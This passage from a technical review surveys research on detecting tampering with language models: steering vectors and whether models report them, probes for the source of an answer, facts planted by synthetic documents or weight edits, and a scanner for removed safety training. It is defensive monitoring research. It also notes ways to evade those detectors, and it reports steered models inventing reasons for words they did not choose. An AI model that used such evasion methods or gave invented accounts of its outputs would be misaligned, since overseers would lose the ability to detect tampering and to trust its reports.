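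Opus 4.1 did best on vectors for abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100. The model also did better when told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had identified the injected concept.

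Models can distinguish an injected concept from the text they are reading. In a second experiment, Lindsey added a word's vector while the models read an unrelated sentence. The models could often repeat the sentence correctly when asked to, and name the injected word when asked what word they were thinking about. All of the models performed well above chance.

A third experiment shows that steering can also make a model give a false explanation of where its words came from. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the conversation as if the model had said it, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the activations of the preceding sentence, Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason.

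### Steering only the earlier text

In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector is still active while the model answers, so it could push the answer towards "yes" directly. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed this possibility in *Latent Introspection* by steering a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first turn of a two-turn conversation. When the model answered the question in the second turn, the only trace of the vector was in the KV cache.

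By default, the model denied that anything had happened, but its intermediate layers contained a clear signal that it had detected the injection. The researchers found this signal with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. The signal faded in the last few layers.

When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included accurate information in the prompt about how introspection could work in a language model, the model's sensitivity to injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. False positives rose by only 0.6%, which suggests that the information did not simply persuade the model to say yes. The model could also identify, to some extent, which of nine concepts the researchers had injected.

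The default denials therefore don't show that the information is missing. An operator who can read activations may find evidence of steering in the middle layers even when the model's answer contains none.

### Training a model to report steering

Fonseca Rivera tested whether fine-tuning could make these reports reliable, using seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The training data included 500 concepts in 21 categories, from "hammer" to "courage", injected as vectors at six strengths between 0.5 and 16. The vector was injected only at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the layers. The model had to name the injected concept, and to deny any injection when there was no vector or only random noise. Half of the data was ordinary instructions, included to preserve the model's general abilities. Training took around four hours per model on a single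 GPU.

The test used 121 new concepts:

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

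None of the trained models raised a false alarm on clean inputs in this test. But the true false-positive rate is probably not zero, since a further test that varied the position of the injected token found rates of 4 to 6% in Gemma 2 9B.

Detection rose steeply with injection strength, as the matched-filter formula predicts. Gemma detected none of the injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. It was also fairly hard to mislead, still naming the right concept 89% of the time when the prompt gave a different concept as the injected one. This fell to 70% when the system prompt gave a different topic for the conversation.

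To see how closely a vector had to match the training kind, Fonseca Rivera made new vectors for the same sort of concepts by other methods and scaled them all to the same length:

| How the vector was made | Cosine with the training kind | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (used in training) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Difference of cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
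| Logistic regression probe | 0.86 | 91% |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 1% |
| Independent component analysis | 0.29 | 3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Gemma had learned to recognise a family of directions and detected almost no vectors outside it. The models detected no random directions, partly because they were trained to deny detecting anything when given noise. That training makes sense if the aim is to report meaningful thoughts, but a monitor should ideally report any intervention. Gemma detects the usual difference-of-means vectors well, but someone could evade detection by computing the vector with principal component analysis instead.

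### Detecting steering doesn't prevent it

The training damaged the models' other abilities, most severely in Gemma and less in the Qwen models. Gemma's score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Fonseca Rivera recovered some of this loss by scaling down the learned changes to the parameters. With the changes at 90% of full size, Gemma still detected every injection in the test, and its scores rose to 58.0% on MMLU and 33.2% on GSM8K. With the changes at half size, its scores were nearly back to normal, but it detected only 43% of the injections.

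In Fonseca Rivera's test, all five models were easier to steer after being trained to recognise steering than before. The test used 150 factual questions, with vectors that pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. The rate of that answer rose least in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 24.2% to 28.6%, and most in Gemma, from 14.1% to 39.6%.

Some of this increase occurs because strong steering often makes an untrained model's responses incoherent, and incoherent responses don't count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer instead.

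The results on harmful requests are harder to dismiss. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of them before the training and 23% after it. Fine-tuning for almost any purpose can weaken refusals, so this increase may have little to do with detection. But a vector that promotes compliance also had a larger effect on the trained model. At the highest strength, it raised the compliance rate by 32 percentage points, compared with 18 for the original model.

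A model can resist steering without being trained to detect it. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrects itself partway through a response while the steering is still on. The correction may depend only on the off-topic text already in the response, in which case a monitor that reads the text could also detect the drift.

### How an added vector leads to a "yes"

Fonseca Rivera investigated how the trained Gemma model turns so many different vectors into the same report by subtracting its activations in an ordinary run from those in a steered run at each layer. At the injection layer, the differences for different concepts pointed in different directions. By the last layer they had largely converged, with their average cosine similarity to a shared "detection direction" rising steadily from about 0.2 to 0.75.

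A simple formula describes most of this change. If v is the vector for a concept and Δ is the difference it causes at the last layer, then

Δ ≈ Av + b,

where the matrix A and the constant vector b are the same for every concept. On concepts left out of the fit, the predicted Δ had a cosine of 0.85 with the real one. Merely rescaling v gave 0.44, so the layers in between must rotate the vector as well as amplify it.

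Adding the predicted difference, Av + b, directly at the last layer is also enough to cause the report. This gave a detection probability of 0.503, compared with 0.502 in a normal steered run. Adding the original vector there gave 0.326. For the concept "anger", the rotation turns a vector with almost no effect on the answer into one that strongly promotes "Yes" and suppresses "No".

The original Gemma model transforms added vectors in a similar way, but towards a different direction, so the training seems to have redirected an existing process. No small group of attention heads was responsible for the detection, since disabling the five most important heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%.

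Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied Gemma 3 27B, which had no special training in detecting injections. At the layer and strength they chose, the model reported about 39% of injections, with no false positives. They broke its feed-forward blocks into features using transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate what a block computes, and found two groups of features that mattered for detection.

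Gate features promote the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injected vector gets stronger, whether the engineer adds or subtracts it. When the researchers reset the 200 most important gates in steered runs to their unsteered values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the steered values into runs without an injection made the model report one up to 25.1% of the time.

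Evidence carriers sit in earlier layers, just after the injection. Each responds to vectors in a particular direction and suppresses the gates. Some relate to the injected concept, such as geological terms for "granite", while others relate to interjections and informal changes of subject. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and removing the top-ranked ones made little difference. But removing all the carriers connected to the main gate roughly doubled that gate's activation. An injection therefore activates many carriers weakly, and together they switch off the gates, which stops the model from defaulting to "No".

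This mechanism comes largely from training after pretraining. The pretrained version of Gemma reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues traced the change in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published copies from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example responses, OLMo reported a thought more often in ordinary runs than in steered ones. The next stage was direct preference optimisation, where a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Afterwards, the detection rate exceeded the false-positive rate by 9.8 percentage points.

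The researchers repeated this step with 5,000 pairs and got a gap of 14.4 points. The gap disappeared when they shuffled which response was preferred, and training on only the preferred responses didn't produce it. The topic of the pairs made little difference. It isn't clear why comparing responses has this effect, since none of the pairs were about steering.

Later training also seems to suppress this ability, possibly because models learn to deny having thoughts or inner states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction responsible for refusals from Gemma's activations, detection at a lower strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false positives also rose from 0 to 7.3%. They got better results by training one constant vector and adding it in every run, which raised detection on new concepts by up to 75 percentage points without any false positives.

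Such a constant vector is itself a form of steering. If adding one vector can make a model much more likely to report another, adding a different vector could probably make it less likely to do so.

### Other explanations for a "yes"

The most common objection to these experiments is that an added vector might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that a general shift towards "yes" explained the apparent success of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering might also make the model less certain of everything, which would move confident "yes" and "no" answers towards fifty-fifty. Since models normally answer the question about injected thoughts with a confident "no", the resulting rise in "yes" answers would also look like detection.

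Lindsey tested for both effects with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injection did not increase the number of affirmative answers. But counting answers can miss a general shift toward "yes". For example, a vector could add 4 to the log-odds of "yes" for every question. For a factual question that starts at −10, the probability of "yes" would rise from 0.005% to 0.25%, which is hardly noticeable. For a question about injected thoughts that starts at −2, it would rise from 12% to 88%. A better control would compare the log-odds with and without injection.

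Godet compared the two kinds of question in Mistral-22B and found a similar shift on both, according to Macar and colleagues. But Godet later found that the model could still detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers. The cache experiment is also hard to explain by a general shift toward "yes", which wouldn't help the model identify which of nine concepts was present.

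Macar and colleagues offer further evidence that a simple bias toward "yes" doesn't explain detection. If detection depended on how far a vector pushes the model along one "yes" direction, reversing the vector should prevent it. They paired concepts that the model usually detected and steered with the difference between each pair's vectors, in both directions. For 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection in both directions. Disabling the features that most strongly promote "Yes" also had no meaningful effect.

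But their results don't completely rule out a general shift. Many of the gate features are active in negative answers to all sorts of questions. If an injection also weakens those gates when the question is about penguins or the sun, the mechanism they found would partly explain the shift towards "yes".

Another objection is that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that this often happened when they repeated the experiment on large open models. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words, especially "apple", and came earlier in the response than correct ones. One version of Opus 4 in Lindsey's study also often chose "apple" when there was no injection, so the word seems to be a default guess. Macar and colleagues found that detecting an injection and naming its concept depend on largely separate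 mechanisms, which is consistent with models detecting injections they can't name.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises the most serious objection for questions of provenance. It compared changes to a model's internal state with changes to its input, and found that models could not reliably tell the two apart. The models seem to detect that something is odd, but not that someone has interfered with their activations. This is consistent with Lindsey's result that models can keep an injected word separate from the sentence they are reading, because a model can keep two pieces of content apart without being able to tell which came from the prompt.

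Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) reproduced the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the models' apparent introspection had other explanations. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent ability, which generally weakens the case for introspection. Models also often deny having mental states because of how they were trained to describe themselves, which complicates the evidence. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are models that only their developers can examine, so Shiller argues that researchers at those companies now have to show that their models are different.

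That seems fair for the claim that models introspect. The best results without special prompting or training come from Opus 4 and 4.1, and outsiders can't add vectors to either model. But an operator has less need to settle whether models introspect. An alarm that detects unusual activations is useful even if it involves nothing like introspection, provided the operator knows what else sets it off.

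### What a monitor can learn from the answer

A model's report that it is being steered is much stronger evidence than its denial. Suppose a model reports 20% of injections and raises a false alarm in 3% of ordinary runs, the highest rate that is plausible given Lindsey's 100 clean trials. A "yes" then multiplies the odds of steering by about seven, while a "no" reduces them by less than a fifth. This calculation assumes that unsteered runs are ordinary traffic. An unusual prompt could also produce a "yes", as Singh and colleagues found, so the operator would still have to find out whether steering or the prompt had caused it.

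Training a model to detect steering makes its denials more informative, but only for vectors like those in its training. For such vectors, a "no" from the trained Qwen 2.5 32B would reduce the odds of steering by a factor of about 22. The trained Gemma detected 1% of vectors made by principal component analysis, so its "no" provides very little evidence against steering with that kind of vector. Most of the tests used vectors for single words and concepts. In practice, operators use vectors to make a model more compliant or less aware of being tested, and these might be easier or harder to detect.

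A customer who sees only text could still ask a model whether it is being steered, and could supply the kind of explanation that worked so well on Qwen. But a provider that secretly steers a model can also instruct or train it to deny this. Without a clean copy of the same model for comparison, the customer also would not know how often it says "yes" when nobody is steering it.

An operator is in a better position to detect steering, because the KV cache keeps traces of it. At the end of a conversation, the operator could copy the cache, add a question about injected thoughts, and read the answer without disturbing the user. Reading the middle layers while the model processes the question may work better, because the last layers weaken the signal. In a model trained to report steering, the operator could measure the detection direction itself. All of these checks depend on the model's parameters,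 so anyone who can change the parameters could disable the checks.

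## Reading whether an answer came from the prompt, from training or from a later change

An answer that wasn't steered could still come from the prompt, from pretraining, or from a later change to the parameters. Researchers have mostly treated this as two separate problems. They have had good results distinguishing answers found in the prompt from answers recalled from the parameters. It is harder to tell whether a recalled answer was learned in pretraining or planted later.

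### Prompt or memory

A probe for the source of an answer needs training examples whose source is certain. A model shown a passage that contains the answer may have already known the answer, so the source is unclear. Brink and colleagues therefore built AttriWiki, a data set in which each answer has only one available source.

They started from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, choose up to three names from each passage, for example "King Henry III" from a passage about the Battle of Evesham. They then tested whether the model under study could already produce each name, with three prompts: a direct question, a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, and the passage itself, cut off just before the name. They counted a name as known if the model answered at least one prompt correctly.

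If the model could recall the name, GPT-4o-mini deleted every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to answer from memory. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini left the name in and deleted a different one, so that signs of editing would not reveal the label. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence in which the name should come next, and the model completed it. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 labelled examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

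The main probe blends the layers before classifying:

h̄ = c(1)h(1) + c(2)h(2) + … + c(L)h(L)

Here L is the number of layers. The layer coefficients c are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns them while learning to estimate the probability that the answer came from memory, using h̄ as input. At the first token of the answer, the largest coefficients were at layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 19 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. At the last token of the name, they were two to five layers earlier.

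Brink and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A probe on the final layer alone reached 0.84 to 0.90. The blended probe reached 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. A monitor could therefore get a fairly reliable reading as soon as the answer begins.

Some of this accuracy may come from the wording of the passages. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, where guessing would give about 0.5.

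More seriously, the labels coincide with two other differences between the examples. The memory examples all use names that the model learned in training and that are missing from the text, while the context examples all use names that it didn't learn and that the text contains. The probe could have learned to detect familiar names, or answers that repeat something in the prompt, rather than the source of the answer.

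In further tests, when the model knew the answer and also had a passage containing it, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the passage. A probe that only detected familiar names would not do this, so familiarity doesn't explain the results. The presence of a passage doesn't explain them either, since the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory when the passage was irrelevant.

It is harder to rule out that the probes only detect repetition. Brink and colleagues tested this with decoys, passages that contain the right answer word for word but in an unrelated context. The blended linear probe was right 72% of the time. A slightly larger probe, a small neural network that had done marginally better on AttriWiki, fell to 54%, close to guessing. The larger probe had apparently learned to spot repetition, while the linear probe had learned something more. Brink and colleagues didn't check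 that every decoy was really irrelevant, so a few of the linear probe's errors may be correct readings.

The transfer results look better but are less informative about this problem. Without retraining, the linear probe was 92 to 99.6% accurate on SQuAD, where the answers come from a passage, and on WebQuestions, which has no passages. It also worked on prompts that contradict what the model learned in training, with an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe trained on such conflicts. But in all three data sets, the answers that come from the prompt are also the ones that repeat it, so only the decoys test whether the probe detects use of the prompt or just repetition.

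Accuracy also depends on the subject. On questions about companies and their products, the F1 on contradictory prompts fell to 0.37 in Mistral and 0.54 in Llama, because AttriWiki contains almost no such facts. An operator would have to train the probe on the kind of text the model handles and retrain it for each new model. Extending AttriWiki to Qwen cost only $2.33 in GPT-4o-mini fees and took about ten hours on one GPU.

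The probe can only attribute an answer to the prompt or to memory. It would give one of these labels even to an answer produced by steering or a planted fact, and neither label would alert the operator.

### How a model names its source

A simpler method is to ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the model's reply in *Context or Knowledge*. They used two OLMo and two Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and 155 candidate facts on topics such as capitals, chemical symbols, authors and inventors.

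The model reads a one-sentence document, answers a question, and then has to say whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the expected pattern is:

| Document | Answer | Source the model names |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
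| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs that fitted this pattern, which they call eligible. In every condition but one, 92 to 100% of runs were eligible. The exception was OLMo-3-7B with a document about something else, where 81 to 82% were eligible because the model often refused to answer.

They considered three ways the model could identify the answer's source. It could reread the document when asked, judge whether the answer agrees with what it learned in training, or use a trace that the earlier computation left in the KV cache. All documents for a given fact had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could move cache entries between runs without shifting any positions.

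Researchers tested whether models reread the document to name the source of an answer. After the model had answered, they deleted the document's cache entries or replaced them with those of another document, leaving the cache of the question and answer unchanged. This never changed the source that any of the four models named. For example, a model that had read that the capital was Tokyo still named the document as its source after that document was replaced with one about Canada. The model could quote the new document in every eligible run, so it wasn't ignoring it.

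To test the other two explanations, they paired runs that had the same question and answer but different documents. In one run the model might have read that the capital is Paris, and in the other a sentence about snow. They copied the cache of the question and answer from one run, the donor, into the other, the recipient. Every eligible report then matched the donor's, in all four models and in both directions. The answer and the recipient's document stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. Copying the cache from a run with the same kind of document did not change the reports.

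The results largely held on longer Wikipedia paragraphs, where 97.2 to 100% of reports followed the donor. In three of the models, transplanting only the question's cache changed 75 to 100% of reports, while transplanting only the answer's cache changed at most 3%. In OLMo-3.1-32B, each part's effect depended on the direction of the transplant.

The trace turned out to be simple enough to steer. For each layer, Afendulev and colleagues averaged the cached values over the question or the answer, and computed

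d = mean of V with a supporting document − mean of V with an irrelevant document.

In the two smaller models, they then replaced each value V with V ± αd after the model had answered but before they asked it about the source. They tested each direction on kinds of facts they had not used to calculate it. At a strength of 3, this reversed 98.9 to 100% of reports for all four kinds of document. At a strength of 1, which matches the natural difference between the two kinds of run, it reversed between 0 and 43%. Random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1% at strengths up to 3.

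That last result could mean that the direction works only when exaggerated. A further experiment argues against this. The researchers transplanted the whole cache again, but restored the recipient's original component along the fitted direction. For a donor value v(D), a recipient value v(R) and a direction u of length 1, the edited value is

v = v(D) − (v(D)·u)u + (v(R)·u)u.

After they made a similar correction to the keys, the transplant changed only 1.1% of reports in OLMo and none in Qwen. Transferring just the donor's components along these directions, without exaggerating them, and leaving the rest of the cache alone changed 97.9% of reports in OLMo and 100% in Qwen. These components make up only 12 to 16% of the squared difference between the two runs' cached values, and 25 to 36% of the squared difference between their keys. When they instead restored other directions that carried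 a similar share, the transplant still changed almost every report.

The same directions also affect where the model gets its answer. Adding them to the values while the model read the question and answered could make it switch between "Tokyo" and "Paris", even against an explicit instruction. Steering towards memory switched 71% of answers in OLMo and 51% in Qwen, and steering towards the document switched 85% in OLMo and 73% in Qwen. Random directions had little effect, except that they switched 24% of OLMo's answers towards the document.

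None of this shows that models are generally right about where their answers came from. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs with the expected report, so their experiments could not measure accuracy. They also used only one wording of the source question and dialogues of under 300 tokens.

It is also unclear what the trace records. Unlike an irrelevant document, a supporting one makes the answer available, and the model probably uses it. The researchers tried to separate availability from use by keeping the document the same and changing only whether the instruction was to trust the document or memory. The resulting direction also changed reports, but the two instructions often led to different answers, so the direction might reflect the answer itself.

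This matters most when the document and the model's memory agree. A model that knows the capital of France and also reads it in a document will name the document as the source of its answer, and the probe of Brink and colleagues usually gives the same verdict. Models may copy whenever they can, or both methods may only be detecting that the answer was there to copy. The decoys come closest to separating these explanations, but the probe was least reliable on them.

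The main lesson for a monitor is that anyone who can write to the cache can change which source a model names for its answer without changing the conversation's text. Similarly, in Lindsey's experiment, steering Claude on the earlier text led it to accept a planted word as its own.

### When the model learned it

Once a monitor has established that an answer came from memory, it still has to determine whether the model learned it during pretraining or later. Activations carry some information about when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about 16,000 famous people, each renamed with a random string so that the model could not use what it already knew about them.

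They then asked the model about these people, recorded the activations, and averaged them for each of the six stages. Along one direction, the averages lay in the order of training. A linear probe distinguished people in the first stage from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people it was not trained on. Neighbouring stages were harder to separate. The probe did no better than chance on a model that had learned all six sets together, so its accuracy did not come from some other difference between the sets.

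The direction runs from people the model has never encountered to those it has seen most recently. Training again on an old set moved that set to the recent end, and training on a set for longer moved it the same way, so the direction isn't a simple record of dates. The information also fades, with accuracy falling to about 63% after 30 more passes through all the data mixed together.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test whether the probe can tell if a fact comes from pretraining or from a later change, which is what an operator would like to know. All six of their stages were fine-tuning, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters. The probe also needs labelled examples from each stage, which an operator who suspects a hidden change won't have. But the direction was roughly the same in four separate fine-tuning runs from the same starting model, so an operator might be able to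 find it by fine-tuning a spare copy and then use it on the suspect model.

### Facts planted with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning plants a fact in a model by training it on many documents written as if the fact were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested whether facts planted this way look like genuine knowledge. For each false fact, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model used this description to generate 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages to keep the trained model from bringing up the planted fact in unrelated conversations.

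The facts came in four kinds:

| Kind of fact | Example of a planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before the training data ends, but plausible | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtly wrong | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obviously wrong | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

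Researchers trained a linear truth probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. They then applied it at layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B to pairs of statements, each made up of a planted falsehood and the fact it replaced. For most pairs, the probe classed the falsehood as true and the original fact as false. The exceptions were mainly obvious falsehoods. A convincing system prompt had much the same effect on the probe's output as training on synthetic documents, so the probe would not help to tell a prompted belief from a trained one.

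Such a probe can classify a planted fact as true even if the fact differs from genuine knowledge in other ways. The adversarial probe tests for any such difference. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a linear probe at layer 15 to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. If the probe still classified a planted falsehood as true, no single direction learned from the other topics could identify it as false.

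The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ends and three of the five plausible ones from before. These two kinds of falsehood contradict the model's other knowledge least. They would also be the most useful to an attacker, since a false report of a recent event could do real damage.

The 20 planted true facts are a control. Without them, the probe could have succeeded by recognising anything the model had learned from synthetic documents, or had learned recently, as in the experiments of Krasheninnikov and colleagues. The probe had to class planted truths as true, so it could not rely on either cue alone. It also classed the unplanted facts correctly, which shows that it recognised ordinary knowledge.

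However, this control removes evidence that is useful for detecting provenance. An operator who wants to know whether someone changed the model would benefit from a probe that flags everything learned from synthetic documents, whether true or false. Slocum and colleagues came closer to this when they also trained the probe without the planted truths. That probe caught more of the plausible falsehoods from before the end of the training data, but it still missed some of them and all the later events.

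Successfully detecting a planted fact doesn't show that the model doubts it. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see which features the adversarial probe relied on. Some were active on hypothetical scenarios, and others on conventional or unsurprising text. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have used this difference. An attacker could probably remove it by writing plainer documents. How firmly models hold planted beliefs under questioning is a separate matter that depends on behaviour as well as activations.

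The probe was also trained on other falsehoods planted in the same model by the same method, and an operator rarely has such examples. An operator could create them in a spare copy of the model, but would first have to guess how the attacker wrote the documents.

### Facts changed by direct edits

A knowledge edit can change, for example, who a model names as Germany's chancellor, and it needs no documents. Methods fall into two main families. ROME and MEMIT locate the feed-forward layers that seem to hold a fact and calculate a change to their weights. MEND and MALMEN use a second network, trained in advance, to predict which weight changes will produce the new answer.

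*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) introduced the task of detecting such edits. The experiments used two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and two sets of facts. For each question, the researchers recorded the last layer's activation at the last token, along with the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They trained a classifier called AdaBoost, which combines many simple decision rules, on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The table gives the range of F1 scores over the two models and two sets of facts:

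| Editing method | Activations only | Output probabilities only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.86–0.97 | 0.89–0.96 | 0.91–0.98 |
| MEMIT | 0.65–0.80 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.74–0.89 |
| MEND | 0.53–0.60 | 0.73–0.82 | 0.54–0.81 |
| MALMEN | 0.49–0.63 | 0.65–0.74 | 0.62–0.76 |

The same procedure scored 0.46 to 0.51 on unedited models. Activations are therefore very good for detecting ROME edits, fairly good for MEMIT edits and nearly useless for edits made with the other two methods. Output probabilities work better for those two methods, though still not well.

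The model's output probabilities help identify edited facts because edited models tend to be unusually confident of the new answer. The editing method MEND also made models more confident about unedited facts, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Another method, MALMEN, raised confidence only slightly.

The classifier did well on fine-tuned versions of the same model, which matters because many people download models that someone else has adapted. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the F1 was 0.95, compared with 0.97 on the original. Switching to a different set of facts as well lowered the scores somewhat for ROME and MEMIT. For MALMEN, the scores in one direction of transfer fell to 0.26 on GPT-J and 0.07 on GPT-2 XL, much worse than guessing.

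Later work explains why ROME and MEMIT edits are so easy to detect. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that edits to unrelated facts depend on many of the same parameters. They used 3,000 edits to train a single mask, which sets selected parameters to zero. On edits not used in training, the mask made the model prefer the original answer again in 68 to 82% of cases, while zeroing 4.5 to 15.3% of the parameters in the edited layer.

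The original fact must therefore still have been in the model. Holmov and colleagues traced the effect to attention. The edited layer writes an exaggerated signal into the residual stream, and the attention heads in later layers respond to it so strongly that the model doesn't output the original answer. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer 35 times as large as normal. The edited model gave the edited answer an average probability of 0.87, while the original model had given its own answer 0.05. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits seem to depend on this mechanism.

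Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, also found that attention in the middle and later layers promotes the new answer. In their analysis, the feed-forward blocks help attention suppress the original fact, whereas Holmov and colleagues found that later feed-forward blocks behave much as they did before the edit. The old answer often survives editing. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered it for 80% of edited facts by adding a learned signal to the model's input, without changing the parameters. They tested three models and five editing methods. An auditor could treat a second, suppressed answer as a sign of editing, provided the signal doesn't change the model's answers about unedited facts.

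These methods need a list of facts to check, and a model contains too many to check them all. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a list by inferring the edit from the parameters. They took 600 copies of a model's feed-forward matrix, each with a different edit, and inserted them into the model one at a time. They gave the model a fixed, meaningless input and trained the other parameters in that layer until the model produced the edited answer. For new edits made with ROME and a close variant, the trained model produced the edited answer in 89 to 99.7% of cases, and in 85 to 99.7% when the kind of fact was missing from the training data.

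They could also undo many edits without knowing what had changed. An edit made with ROME adds a simple, strong pattern to the matrix. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into components ordered by strength, and deleting the strongest few removes much of the edit. This restored the original answer in 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 80% for Llama 3 8B, but only 63% for Qwen2.5 7B. The method requires access to the parameters but not an original copy of the model, so someone who downloads a model from an unknown source could use it.

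The easiest edits to detect also require the fewest resources to make. The 2024 classifier was designed for an operator who knows which editing method the attacker used, and it was not tested on fine-tuning. An attacker with the resources to generate 40,000 documents can plant a fact without leaving this kind of exaggerated signal. If the fact is plausible, even the adversarial probe may miss it.

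### Scanning a whole model

An operator can test a downloaded model for signs of tampering before using it, instead of checking single answers. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Google Cloud for one kind of tampering, the removal of safety training. Thousands of "uncensored" models, which have had this training removed, are available online.

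The scanner is called AMS, for Activation-based Model Scanner. It runs 16 pairs of prompts through the model, for example a request for help building a bomb and one for help building a birdhouse. It takes the activation at the last token of each prompt and computes the direction v̂ between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1. It then measures how far apart the two groups lie along it:

separation = (mean of h·v̂ over harmful prompts − mean of h·v̂ over harmless prompts)/s,

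where s is the typical standard deviation within a group. The scanner tries the layers between 40 and 80% of the way through the model and keeps the one with the largest separation. It does the same for two more concepts, attempts to override the model's instructions and requests that the model should refuse. A separation above 3.5 counts as intact safety training, and one below 2 as missing. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a GPU.

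A second check compares the model with a stored record of the original. The model fails if the cosine between the old and new directions is below 0.8, or if the separation has changed by more than 20%.

Messenger tested 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Seven had ordinary instruction training, two were base models without it, and five had been modified to refuse less. The scanner classified each model using thresholds calculated from only the other 13, and it got 10 of the 14 right (71%).

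In two of the four errors, the scanner was arguably right and the label wrong. Mistral-7B-Instruct is labelled as an ordinary instruction-trained model, but its separation was only 1.4 and it complied with 95% of harmful requests. The scanner also gave a modified Llama model a worse rating than its label implied, and that model complied with 93%. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed easily with a separation of 5.7, even though it complied with 57%. Across all 14 models, separation and compliance correlated at −0.55, so high separation is only a rough sign of safe behaviour.

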